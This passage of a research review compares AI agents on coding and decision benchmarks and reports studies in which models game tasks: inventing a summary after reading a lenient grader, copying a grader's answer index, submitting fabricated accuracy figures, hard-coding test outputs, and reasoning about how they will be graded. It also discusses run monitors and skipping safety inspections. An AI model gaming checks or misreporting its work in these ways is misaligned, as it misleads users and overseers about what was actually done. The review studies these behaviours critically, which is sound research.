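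DeepSeek V3.2 is the main counterexample. It made more calls before editing than Claude Haiku 4.5 but succeeded less than half as often. It was also unreliable, solving 31% of tasks on the first attempt and 71% at least once in five attempts. Mateega and colleagues measured how much the share of passed tests varied between attempts at the same task. The standard deviation averaged 0.323 for DeepSeek V3.2, the highest of the ten models they list, and 0.027 for Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest.

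Yet Opus 4.5 made its first successful edit at turn 5.2 on average, earlier than any other model except Grok 4.1 Fast. This figure may be unreliable. Going by the logs, Opus 4.5 made successful edits in fewer than one turn per run, which can't be right for a model that solved 84% of tasks on its first attempt. The count may have missed edits it made through shell commands.

The ranking also depends on the measure. Grok Code Fast 1 had the highest ratio of reading calls to editing calls, at 5.29, which the researchers describe as the most deliberative behaviour, but it succeeded in only 9.0% of runs. By another measure, it edited prematurely, meaning before it had read three different files, in more than 70% of its runs. Only the ratio counts searches and folder listings as reading.

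### Giving an agent more chances to look

An older benchmark, *Breakpoint* (Hariharan, Girit and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to testing the value of inspection because it varied how many tool calls an agent could make. The researchers deleted or damaged functions in real projects and asked agents to repair them. In some tasks the agent knew which function to repair, and in others it had to find the damage.

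OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini gathered the most information in both kinds of task, but Claude 3.7 did as well with fewer calls. The predecessor of o4-mini, o3-mini, read very little in Xiang and colleagues' study of reproducing algorithms. The two small OpenAI reasoning models were therefore at opposite extremes, although on different tasks.

Hariharan and colleagues found that when the agent knew which function to repair, o4-mini kept improving as its budget of tool calls grew, while the non-reasoning model GPT-4o levelled off. The tasks o4-mini solved involved longer functions than those GPT-4o solved, but the functions were no more connected to the rest of the program. Raising o4-mini's budget from 8 tool calls to 32 mainly helped it with highly connected functions. The researchers infer that reasoning helps most with complicated code in one place, while interacting with the project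 helps most with code that affects many other parts.

That division is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reading. The larger budget also let the agent submit up to eight fixes instead of two, and it saw test results after each one. The comparison with GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either, because the two models differ in other ways.

### Looking at the running program

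*CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the same repair tasks under two conditions. In both, the agent could read code and run tests. In one, it could also view screenshots of the running program and use the mouse and keyboard. The table shows the average success of eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.

| Tasks | Number | Code only | Code and running program |
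|---|---|---|---|
| Web, fully specified in text | 22 | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| Games, fully specified in text | 20 | 10.6% | 10.0% |
| Web, partly specified in visual material | 14 | 8.9% | 50.9% |
| Games, partly specified in visual material | 9 | 2.8% | 26.4% |
| Server operations, partly specified in visual material | 20 | 0.6% | 48.8% |
| Mobile apps, partly specified in visual material | 20 | 0.6% | 39.4% |

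The large gains in the last four rows are mostly by design. In one mobile task, for example, the agent has to reproduce the gear connections shown in a drawing that it can see only in the app. In the first two rows, which are more informative, the instructions and code fully specified the task, and being able to look at the program made no difference on average.

Individual models varied around this average. GPT-6 Astra solved 12 of the 22 fully specified web tasks with the running program and 6 without it. Other models did worse with it, partly because a correct fix counted only if the agent had also followed the rules on tool use and observation. Claude Sonnet 5 got no credit on the web tasks, although half of its fixes were correct.

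The researchers also reviewed a sample of runs in detail. In 116 of these, the agent had access to the running program and changed the code. The agent observed the relevant behaviour before its first edit in 83 of the 116, including all 32 server runs but only 14 of the 31 game runs.

They then compared runs in which the agent did or didn't check the running program after its last edit. These are the shares of correct fixes, weighted to represent all the runs and not just the sample:

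| Tasks | Checked after last edit | Didn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 61.3% (24 runs) | 5.7% (7 runs) |
| Games | 16.6% (7 runs) | 12.8% (11 runs) |
| Server operations | 68.1% (23 runs) | 5.9% (9 runs) |
| Mobile apps | 83.7% (10 runs) | 10.6% (11 runs) |

Wang and colleagues describe these as associations and note that the task and the model may contribute to them. The causation could also be reversed, since a struggling agent may use up its budget before it can make a final check.

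In one case, though, checking clearly helped. GPT-6 Astra fixed a bug in resizing an object in a drawing program, then dragged the object outside its frame and found it could no longer select the object. It fixed that bug too and passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 fixed the resizing but left the selection bug, and both failed. But a check can repeat the original mistake. In a scheduling task, GPT-6 Astra misread part of a chart and then wrote tests based on the same misreading.

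On the web tasks, GPT-6 Astra viewed a median of 7.5 screenshots in successful runs and 19 in failed ones, and Claude Opus 5 viewed 6.5 and 20. As with the length of runs, harder tasks probably explain much of the difference, so counting how often an agent looks would be misleading on its own.

### Whether reasoning explains the reading

Newer models tend to read more before editing, reason more and write better code. A correlation across models can't separate these changes.

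Model type explains a little of the difference in success. The four agents that solved the fewest tasks in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data ran on non-reasoning models: Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Several of the best ran on newer models that can reason, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, but the paper doesn't give their reasoning settings. In OpenHands, the original Kimi K2, a non-reasoning model, solved 65.4% of tasks, not far below GPT-5's 71.8%. Kimi K2 also browsed the code first in the pair of 32-step runs, so a model can learn to read before editing without reasoning training.

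In *IDE-Bench*, reasoning models varied widely in how many calls they made before editing. GPT 5.2 made the most of any model, while DeepSeek R1 made almost as few as the non-reasoning Llama 4 models. However, GPT 5.2 may have run without reasoning, because the researchers don't report its effort setting and its predecessor's default was "none".

DeepSeek R1 made about a third as many calls before editing as DeepSeek V3.2, which seems to support the 2025 claim that reasoning replaces looking. But V3.2 is a later model that can run with or without reasoning, and the paper doesn't say which mode it used. The harness also limited each response to 4,000 tokens, which could have cut R1's reasoning short.

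Reading code before editing it is linked to being a better agent, but reasoning has no clear role in that link. Experiments that change the reasoning effort of a single model are better evidence about the role of reasoning.

Reading first probably helps much less than the correlations suggest. *IDE-Bench* found a gap of 53 percentage points in success between models that made many calls before editing and models that made few. When Engländer and colleagues told agents to explore before acting, success rose by an average of 2.6 points. Their experiment compares the same agents with and without the instruction, but it may understate the benefit of reading, because the instruction may not change behaviour much.

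### Stopping runs that edit early

Mehtiyev and Assunção propose a monitor that flags a run if the agent starts patching too early, so that an operator can stop it before it uses much computing time. Mateega and colleagues also suggest stopping runs early based on the first five to ten tool calls. Neither group tested such a monitor.

The main problem is that the correlations compare agents, while a monitor has to distinguish successful runs from failed runs of the same agent. Claude 3 Opus edits immediately on every kind of task, so the monitor would flag nearly all of its runs, including the 15.1% that succeed. It would flag few runs by Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands, although about 30% of that agent's runs fail. In both cases, the operator would mostly learn which agent was running.

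*IDE-Bench* reports that 63.0% of failed runs involved premature editing, defined as reading fewer than three files before the first edit. The paper doesn't give the rate for successful runs, so this figure doesn't show whether premature editing predicts failure. For example, DeepSeek R1 failed about 333 of its 400 runs, and 298 of those failures involved premature editing. If none of its 67 successful runs did, the failure rate for runs with premature editing would be 100%. If all of them did, it would be 82%, slightly less than the 83% failure rate for all its runs.

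A monitor would also miss most failures by the strongest models. Each of the five best models in *IDE-Bench* failed at least 60 runs, of which between 8 and 30 involved premature editing. Their other failures more often involved repeatedly editing or rereading the same files, which a monitor couldn't detect in the first few steps.

A proper test would run one agent many times on the same tasks and compare the runs where it edited early with the runs where it read first. If the runs with early edits failed much more often, stopping them could save money. Without that evidence, it would be safer for a monitor to tell the agent to read more after an early edit than to stop the run, because stopping would also end some runs that would have succeeded.

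## What reasoning-trained models do with what they find

An agent that looks around before acting may find, besides the code or documents it needs, the program that will score its work, and learn how little that program checks. Specification gaming means scoring well by means the user did not intend, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. Many researchers also call this reward hacking, especially when it happens during training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports that models game their tasks more often after reasoning training, though the reason is less clear.

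### Eight chances to game a task

The researchers built eight settings, each with a fairly easy way to score well without doing the job properly.

| Setting | The model's job | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Help a customer, then share a link for rating the service | Leaving out the link more often for rude customers than for friendly ones |
| Email assistant | Decide which emails the user should read | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than one that recommends a different Slack assistant |
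| Sales | Record the day's confirmed sales, which fall short of a quota | Reaching the quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Answer a question | Choosing a wrong answer after learning that it will score well |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choose between two actions | Choosing the misaligned action because it earns a high reward |
| Data entry (coding) | Complete tasks stored in files | Inventing an answer to a task whose file is empty |
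| Easy programming (coding) | Write a program that passes a set of tests, one of which is wrong | Passing every test, including the wrong one |
| Hard programming (coding) | The same, with harder problems | The same |

Every leading model tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 gamed most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 gamed least often.

Only the data-entry agent has to search for its opportunity. In the other settings, the prompt or the feedback supplies it, so the results mostly show what models do with information rather than how much they inspect.

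In one data-entry run, inspection did lead to gaming. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarize three articles and found that one file was empty. It then read the scoring program, which checked the format of each answer but not its content, and made up a summary of the missing article. Unlike the agents that ignored a planted solution, it used what it had found. It also did well by the measures in earlier sections, because it read the task files and the scoring program before writing its answer.

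The model could have passed honestly. The program accepted any text of 200 to 500 characters, so a note explaining that the file was empty would have passed if it was that long, though a one-line note would have failed. The researchers would not have counted an honest note of the required length as gaming.

### Before and after reasoning training

The researchers compared four pairs of open-weight models, in which the developer had made the second model by training the first one further:

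- DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1
- Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2
- Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B
- OLMo-3-32B-Think-SFT and OLMo-3-32B-Think

Gaming rose by 32% in the OLMo pair, 56% in the DeepSeek pair, and more than 56% in the Mistral and Qwen pairs, where the largest rise was 170%. These increases are relative, so a starting rate of 20% would become 26.4% after a 32% rise and 54% after a 170% rise.

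The OLMo pair is a weaker contrast because its first model could already reason. Its developers had trained it on reasoning written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and it may have picked up some gaming from that reasoning too. The second model then received reinforcement learning and separate training on preferred and rejected answers. Still, because both models write out long reasoning, the 32% rise suggests that the later training adds something beyond the habit of reasoning at length.

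Cuadron and colleagues had compared the same DeepSeek and Qwen pairs in 2025 and found hardly any difference in how much the models relied on feedback. Reasoning training can therefore change what a model does with information even when it doesn't seem to change how readily the model looks for it.

The rate rose by an average of 43% in the five non-coding settings and by an average of 301%, to about four times the starting rate, in the three coding settings. One setting with a very low starting rate can dominate such an average, since a change from 2% to 20% counts as a 900% increase.

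The programming settings also make gaming more likely than most real work does, because each of their problems includes a wrong test. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, 145 programming problems with sound tests and nine with tests that were wrong or rejected some correct answers. Codex wrote the expected answers directly into its program on one of the 145 and four of the nine.

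*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports a much larger gap between two DeepSeek models on multi-step tasks with tools. DeepSeek-V3 exploited a flaw in 0.6% of evaluations and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. DeepSeek trained the two separately from the same base model, V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. The gap may therefore exist as much because V3's training lowered its rate as because R1-Zero's training raised it. The exact figures are also doubtful. V3's reported rate on one group of tasks was 0.4%, which would take more than 200 evaluations to measure, but the design Thaman describes provides fewer than 100 per group.

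### Why gaming might rise

Models without reasoning training may be too weak to reach the loophole. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that these models struggled to make progress in complicated settings such as data entry, and an agent that never gets to the empty file can't invent an answer for it. In the programming settings, gaming also requires a program that passes all the other tests. Lack of skill could explain much of the 301%. It is a poorer explanation in the multiple-choice settings, where any model can pick the rewarded answer, so the 43% average is a better guide to whether training changed what models choose to do.

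It is also easy to mistake skill for good conduct. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put models into small grid games without telling them the goal. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps, but it can also collect points by stepping on and off a single tile. The reasoning model Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and scored 48.4 on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. The non-reasoning version, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, scored −9.1. Çağatan and Zhao describe the Instruct model's play as an exploit, but it also scored −19.9 on the visible reward, so it was playing badly rather than gaming the task successfully. In another game, an agent can make tomatoes look watered without watering them. The reasoning model's visible score was 7.8 and its hidden score 3.8, while the Instruct model scored 5.0 on both.

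In the before-and-after pairs, the reasoning-trained models wrote more often about facts that make gaming possible, such as a scoring program's failure to check content. They may have noticed more of these facts, or they may only have written down what other models notice but don't mention. The researchers couldn't tell which, so the transcripts are hard to interpret. But a difference in what models write down can't explain the higher gaming rates, which depend mainly on what the models did.

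Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested behaviour more directly. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite style. They trained the other copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If the first copy then used the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the model would follow the grader by a margin of 50 percentage points.

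This margin tended to grow during o3's training, while the margins between authorities other than the grader stayed near zero. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded, including in a test where it could finish the task only by using a tool it had promised not to use. Reinforcement learning had therefore changed how the model acted as well as what it wrote.

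*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by OpenAI researchers, describes how o3 increasingly reasoned during training about how its work would be graded, and more often searched its environment for a grader. In one test, the share of runs with reasoning about grading or oversight rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so the rise wasn't just a result of the model writing more. Some of the extra inspection that reasoning-trained agents do may be a search for whatever will score them.

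Training may also have rewarded gaming directly. Developers train reasoning models largely on mathematics and coding problems that a program scores, and a model that exploits a flaw in the program gets the same reward as one that solves the problem. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) deliberately trained gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, in coding environments with exploitable flaws. Its rate of gaming on a separate set of programming tasks, which had no honest solution, rose from 3% to 38%. Gaming can also spread to ordinary problems. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's gaming rate on HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, rose from 4% to 41% after fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on a number puzzle with a flawed check.

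Flawed scoring doesn't always lead models to exploit it more often. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three small models on programming problems with about three tests each, few enough that many wrong programs passed. Over 400 training steps, the wrong programs that earned a reward did not become more common, and the models were already writing the same ones before training.

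Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offer a possible reason for the disagreement. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems and varied the number of problems on which the same wrong answer was accepted. When it was accepted on only one problem, the model usually came to give it less often, because it was rejected on the other 63. When it was accepted on every problem, the model came to give it more often under several training setups. If large models behave similarly, a bug that happens to pass one task's tests shouldn't become more common with training, but a trick that works on most tasks, such as copying the expected outputs into the program, could.

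Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't see how the leading models were trained, so they leave open how much of the gaming comes from exploits that training rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning it teaches. The o3 evidence suggests that rewarded exploits may not be necessary. OpenAI observed very little successful reward hacking while the model's attention to graders grew, although some may have gone undetected.

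Reasoning-trained models do not always game tasks at a high rate. Gabor and colleagues found that gaming declined in successive Anthropic reasoning models, and in Thaman's main tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had rates of zero. Their rates rose to 1.8% and 1.2% on harder versions of the tasks, where honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, which made a shortcut more attractive.

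### More reasoning with the same weights

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort of six models. Overall, all six gamed more at high effort than at low, with the largest difference in OpenAI's models, but the error bars overlapped for three of the six. Every model had at least one setting in which more effort reduced gaming. In the sales setting, for instance, the two Claude models gamed less at higher effort, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gamed more.

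The two Claude models could also run without reasoning, and when they did, they gamed at least as much as they did at high effort. If reasoning during the run were the main cause, they should have gamed least without it. The researchers had suggested beforehand that reasoning could either help a model plan an exploit or give it a chance to reconsider an impulsive one. Both could be true if a little reasoning is enough to stop the impulse and a lot lets the model find a justification, but nobody has tested this.

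Switching reasoning off doesn't undo the effects of training, so the high gaming rate in that mode fits the before-and-after results. The high rate suggests that the training matters more than how long the model reasons on a given task.

### What gaming does to a success rate

An ordinary success rate counts a gamed run as a success. In the data-entry setting, an agent that read the scoring program and invented a summary would pass, while one that didn't read it and reported the empty file in a single line would fail. The agent that inspected more would score higher despite doing worse work. Repeated runs wouldn't expose the problem, because an agent that invents a passing answer every time has a pass^4 of 100%.

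In two runs from Thaman's benchmark, the models cheated in ways that a count of actions would miss. In one, o3 had to extract certain records from a large log, which takes about eight tool calls. It listed the files in its folder, found the grader's index of answers and copied them in two calls, which makes the run look efficient. In the other, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It first read the program that checked submissions, which looks careful, but when it saw that the program never loaded the prediction model, it submitted an empty file with plausible invented figures. The submission passed every automated check, and only a separate recalculation on hidden data exposed it.

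Reading a file that should have been hidden doesn't by itself make an agent's result invalid. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks, checking whether a shortcut was available in each run, whether the agent used it, and whether the score was misleading as a result. Some agents read such a file but didn't use it in their answer, and the audit didn't count those runs against them. A score can also be misleading without any effort from the agent, as when one benchmark gave full marks to an empty submission.

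The researchers measured how much a shortcut inflated an agent's score by subtracting the score without the shortcut from the score with it. On a set of science research problems, agents often found the paper that a problem came from and copied its solution. Runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 out of 1, compared with 0.403 for the others, a difference of 0.447. The other four cases with a suitable comparison had larger gaps, up to the maximum of 1.00 for the empty submission. These five cases show how much shortcuts can inflate scores, but they don't establish the typical amount.

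When a model games an evaluation, the main result can become almost meaningless. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human would take, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

| Treatment of runs in which the model cheated | Estimated time horizon |
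|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measure of the model's ability. Counting cheating as failure may understate that ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting estimate has a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

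### Permission to stop and explicit instructions

In three of the eight settings, data entry and the two kinds of programming, the model can't do everything it is asked. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models that they could skip an impossible task or end the session without submitting a program. In data entry, this cut gaming to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. It worked less well in the programming settings. Across all three, gaming fell sharply for the OpenAI and xAI models but stayed level or rose slightly for the others.

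In another test, the instructions forbade the specific exploit in each of the eight settings. The customer-service model, for example, was told to share the rating link however the conversation went. Gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. In the sales setting, gaming fell almost to zero. In the programming settings it fell only slightly, even though models were told not to hard-code answers for particular tests and to report any test that was wrong.

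The sales result suggests that unclear instructions caused some of the gaming. In the original prompt, meeting the quota was the model's "top priority", while discounts above 10% were only something to "avoid". A model that recorded a sale with a larger discount could have been following the instructions as it understood them. The programming results are harder to excuse this way.

An explicit ban also requires the user to know the loophole in advance, so the researchers expect smaller benefits in real use. Closing loopholes doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. When Thaman restricted access to the grader's files, checked each step and tightened the scoring, the average rate of exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate, calculated separately on hidden data, hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the models could evidently do most of the tasks honestly without the shortcuts.

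## When looking is optional or costly, reasoning models differ among themselves

In most coding benchmarks, opening another file takes an agent little more than some tokens and a few seconds. Other checks cost money or delay a project, and they may be optional. When researchers attached a price to checking, reasoning models responded in very different ways.

### A choice between checking and deploying

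*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) introduced a benchmark called SAFE. The model plays a professional who must decide whether to deploy an AI system. For example, it might play a clinical director with a new assistant for emergency triage. It can inspect evidence about the system's safety before deploying, but it doesn't have to. A successful deployment earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and a delayed or cancelled deployment earns nothing.

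The scenarios cover five fields and vary in four ways:

- Severity: past issues range from a mislabelled setting in the documentation to an error rate 34% higher for a protected group.
- Probability: inspection has a 10%, 40% or 70% chance of revealing an issue.
- Cost: inspection costs 0, 10, 30 or 60 points. In a fifth version, asking for the evidence may instead trigger a mandatory review and cancel the project.
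- Presentation: the prompt offers a named report, mentions that one may exist in the records, or mentions only background records that may be relevant.

Each model attempted each of the 900 scenarios five times. A model that inspects sees the finding, then chooses to halt, proceed or proceed with a partial fix.

The model reads a prompt, writes INSPECT or SKIP, and explains its choice in a few sentences, without operating a real system. Because the prompt offers the inspection and states its price, SAFE can't show whether an agent would notice on its own that something needed checking.

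These are the inspection rates when the prompt offered a named report:

| Model | Overall | Negligible severity | High severity | 10% probability | 70% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 85% | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 51% | 98% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 39% | Near 100% | 60% | 74% |
| o3 | 48.3% | 15% | 89% | 40% | 53% |

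Opus inspected about twice as often as o3. When a finding called for halting, Opus halted every time and o3 did so 88.0% of the time. But Opus inspected even when the likely issue was trivial, so it saw many more findings that gave it no reason to halt. Across all inspections, it halted least often, in 53.0% of cases compared with 70.6% for o3. Tafveez concludes from this that seeking evidence and responding to it are separate traits, but the overall rates don't account for the difference in what the models found.

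### When skipping is the better choice

A low inspection rate looks careless, but the points sometimes favour skipping. Let p be the probability that inspection reveals an issue, q the probability that a launch with that issue fails, and c the cost of inspecting. Assume that a launch without an issue always succeeds, and that an agent that finds an issue halts and earns nothing. The expected scores are then

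skip = 100 − 250pq

inspect = 100(1 − p) − c

so inspecting is better when c is less than p(250q − 100).

Suppose a launch has a 10% chance of an issue that would certainly make it fail, and inspecting first deducts 30 points. Skipping the inspection yields 100 − 25 = 75 points on average and inspecting yields 90 − 30 = 60, so skipping is better. If the chance of an issue is 70%, skipping yields −75 on average and inspecting yields 0.

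The prompt doesn't state q, so the model has to guess it from the severity. The table shows the most that inspection is worth, in points:

| Chance that the issue makes the launch fail | p = 10% | p = 40% | p = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | 60 | 105 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 10 | 17.5 |
| 40% or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, launching is at least as good as halting even when the agent knows about the issue, so the report can't improve its decision.

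When inspecting takes 60 points off the score, it raises the expected score only if an issue is likely and would probably make the launch fail. A model that usually skips inspection in this case may be trying to maximize its expected score. However, a failed launch loses 150 points whether the issue is a slight loss of quality or bias against a protected group. An operator who cares about the people affected might want the model to inspect even when that lowers the expected score.

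### Whether the models neglected probability

Increasing the probability of an issue from 10% to 70% raised the inspection rate by only 13 to 21 percentage points in the three models whose rates had room to rise. Severity had a much larger effect. Yet the models appealed to expected value, which depends on probability, in nearly all their explanations. Tafveez sees a mismatch between the models' explanations and their behavior.

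A less troubling explanation is that the models may have been trying to maximize their scores. Suppose that issues of negligible or low severity never make a launch fail, and that more severe ones always do. For severe issues, an agent that maximized its score would inspect at two of the four point penalties when the probability was 10%, and at all four when it was 70%. For minor issues, the probability wouldn't affect whether it inspected. Averaged over all severities, its inspection rate would rise by 25 percentage points, not much more than the models' rates did. But this doesn't explain why o3 inspected slightly less at 70% than at 40%.

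Tafveez also raised the probability of an issue to 70% in cases where a model had skipped. This changed the decision in 9% of o3's cases, 19% of GPT-5.5's, 30% of Sonnet's and 66% of Opus's. Sonnet mentioned the higher probability in at least 92% of its new explanations but usually still skipped. This can be consistent, because models skip mostly when the issue is minor or the price is high, and a 70% chance of a trivial issue still may not justify paying.

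Presentation provides better evidence that the explanations are incomplete. Most decisions stayed the same when the evidence was presented differently. But in 25 cases per model chosen because presentation had mattered before, replacing the vague background records with a possible report changed 48% to 80% of decisions from skipping to inspecting. The models mentioned this change in only 20% to 68% of their explanations. (A model might reasonably expect a report to be more useful than loose records, but then it could have said so.)

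The label "expected value" is also broad. The judge, a Gemini model, applied it to any explanation for inspecting that compared two considerations, and every prompt supplied numbers to compare. Tafveez acknowledges that this partly explains why the label was so common.

### Prices and obligations

People sometimes avoid information because knowing it would oblige them to act. To test for this in models, Tafveez used 50 scenarios and varied the price of inspection separately from the duty to fix whatever it revealed. These are the inspection rates:

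| Condition | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no obligation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Free, must fix issues, which may delay or cancel the project | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| 60 points, no obligation | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |

All four models always inspected when inspecting was free and carried no obligation. An ideal agent would do the same, because it can ignore anything unhelpful that it learns. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) proves a general version of this result. Inspection fell sharply when it deducted 60 points. These rates are not typical of SAFE as a whole, because some of the 50 scenarios were chosen for their low inspection rates.

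The obligation affected o3 most. When Tafveez kept the duty to fix issues but removed the mention of delay or cancellation, o3's inspection rate recovered from 40% to 86%, so it seems to have been avoiding the threat to its score more than the duty itself. That can be sensible under this scoring, because if inspection reveals a minor issue that would never have made the launch fail, a forced cancellation means o3 gets zero points instead of 100.

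The points don't explain why an obligation sometimes increased inspection. When inspecting meant losing 60 points, adding the duty and the possible delay or cancellation raised GPT-5.5's inspection rate from 33% to 55% and Opus's from 72% to 96%. Tafveez suggests that the wording made inspection look like a required procedure. The version with a mandatory review had a similar effect, and every model except o3 went back to inspecting almost every time.

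SAFE offers one inspection, but an agent often has to decide after each look whether to take another. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) describes this as a choice between exploring, which reduces uncertainty but also the final reward, and committing to an answer. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) gives an example of exploring too much. A model had to choose among 14 options and lost points for each one it inspected. It found the best option, worth 93.29 points, early on but still inspected all 14, which lost it 134 points and left it with −40.71. After training on similar tasks, the model chose the same option but stopped after eight inspections, losing 27 points and finishing with 66.29.

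In another task from the same paper, the untrained model bought stock too early and ran short of money for the most valuable item. The trained model checked all eight items first. These are selected examples, but they show that better judgment can mean more inspection in one task and less in another.

### Paying to see in a grid world

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests agents on a longer task, in which they move around a grid, collect three key fragments and leave through a door. An agent normally sees only the 5-by-5 area around it. It can spend energy on a "scan", which widens the view for one step, or a "measure", which reveals nearby hidden squares, but an agent low on energy is more likely to fail when it moves. What the agent sees can also be wrong, and the rules change during the game.

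The four models that ran with thinking, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, did most of their scanning and measuring in the first few steps. GPT-5 mini did far more of it than the other three, which relied mainly on moving around and looking at what was nearby. Each model played 50 games on each of three grid sizes:

| Model | Games won out of 150 | Average steps in won games, 6×6 grid | Average steps in won games, 10×10 grid |
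|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 43 | 23.2 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57 | 35.1 | 85.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58 | 43.1 | 73.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61 | 30.8 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, non-thinking | 1 | 110.0 | – |

The researchers suggest that sensing early helped GPT-5 mini take fewer steps later. But the step counts include only wins, and GPT-5 mini won the fewest games of the four thinking models. If it won mainly the easier games, its step counts would look low whether or not sensing helped.

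Qwen3 hardly scanned or measured. It used up most of its energy early by interacting with nearby squares, which could turn into either keys or hazards. This is what you'd expect if reasoning encourages an agent to look first, but Qwen3 differs from the other models in many ways besides reasoning. Qwen3 was also at a disadvantage because the prompt required the name of one action and no explanation, which left it nowhere to write any reasoning. The other models could reason before answering.

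### Similar actions in different amounts

Models that use much the same mix of tools can also differ in how much they investigate. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains. One task was to identify unknown ions in a solution by adding reagents and observing the results. Another was to work out a hidden electrical circuit from resistance measurements.

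The models differed less in the kinds of tools they used than in how many calls they made and how much they wrote. There were exceptions; for example, only GPT-4o ran code in the circuit task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer, tended to make the most calls. gpt-oss-120b wrote the most, probably because of its reasoning, so writing more didn't mean investigating more. However, formatting errors affected 41% of its runs and may have distorted its tool-call count.

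This comparison provides little evidence about how reasoning models differ from one another, because gpt-oss-120b may have been the only one of the three models with a separate reasoning phase. GPT-4o is a non-reasoning model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasons only if the request turns thinking on, according to *Adaptive thinking*, a documentation page from Amazon Web Services. The researchers don't mention turning it on.

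Making more calls also didn't ensure that an agent used what it found. Claude left at least one result unused in 81% of the runs analysed, GPT-4o in 77% and gpt-oss-120b in 35%. An agent that gathers more results has more chances to leave one unused, so these figures don't show that Claude was the most prone to ignoring results. In one run, though, Claude got a list of 20 possible molecules that included the correct answer, then guessed other structures one at a time without using the list.

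### How much the reasoning label predicts

All four models in SAFE can reason, but the two that inspected most, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, probably ran with reasoning off, because Tafveez used the default API settings. Opus 4.8 runs without thinking by default, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, and AWS describes the same default for Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5 reasons at medium effort by default, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* documentation page, and o3 always reasons.

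SAFE's answer format puts the decision before the reasons, so without thinking, the Claude models would have written their explanations to justify a choice they had already written down.

The result does not clearly support the 2025 claim that reasoning replaces looking, because both models without reasoning were from Anthropic and both models with reasoning were from OpenAI, so the difference could come from the developer. The average inspection rates of the two pairs differed by 26 percentage points, but the models within each pair differed by nearly as much. Opus inspected 24 points more often than Sonnet, and GPT-5.5 inspected 20 points more often than o3. In the grid world, the model without reasoning looked least, the reverse of the pattern in SAFE.

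Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 can both run with reasoning on or off, so running each both ways on SAFE's scenarios would be a much better test. Tafveez doesn't report this comparison.

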